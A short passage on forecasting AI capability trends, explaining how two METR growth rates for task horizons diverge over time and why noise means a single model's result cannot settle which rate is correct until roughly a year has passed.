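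A forecaster should also state which readings would count against the forecast. After six months, METR's two rates implied horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.9. The noise in the example series typically produces almost as large a gap between two readings even when nothing has changed, so a single model's result in August 2025 could not have shown which rate was right. By February 2026 the forecasts differed by a factor of more than three. An analyst could have calculated both figures in March 2025 and told readers to wait about a year before judging between the rates.
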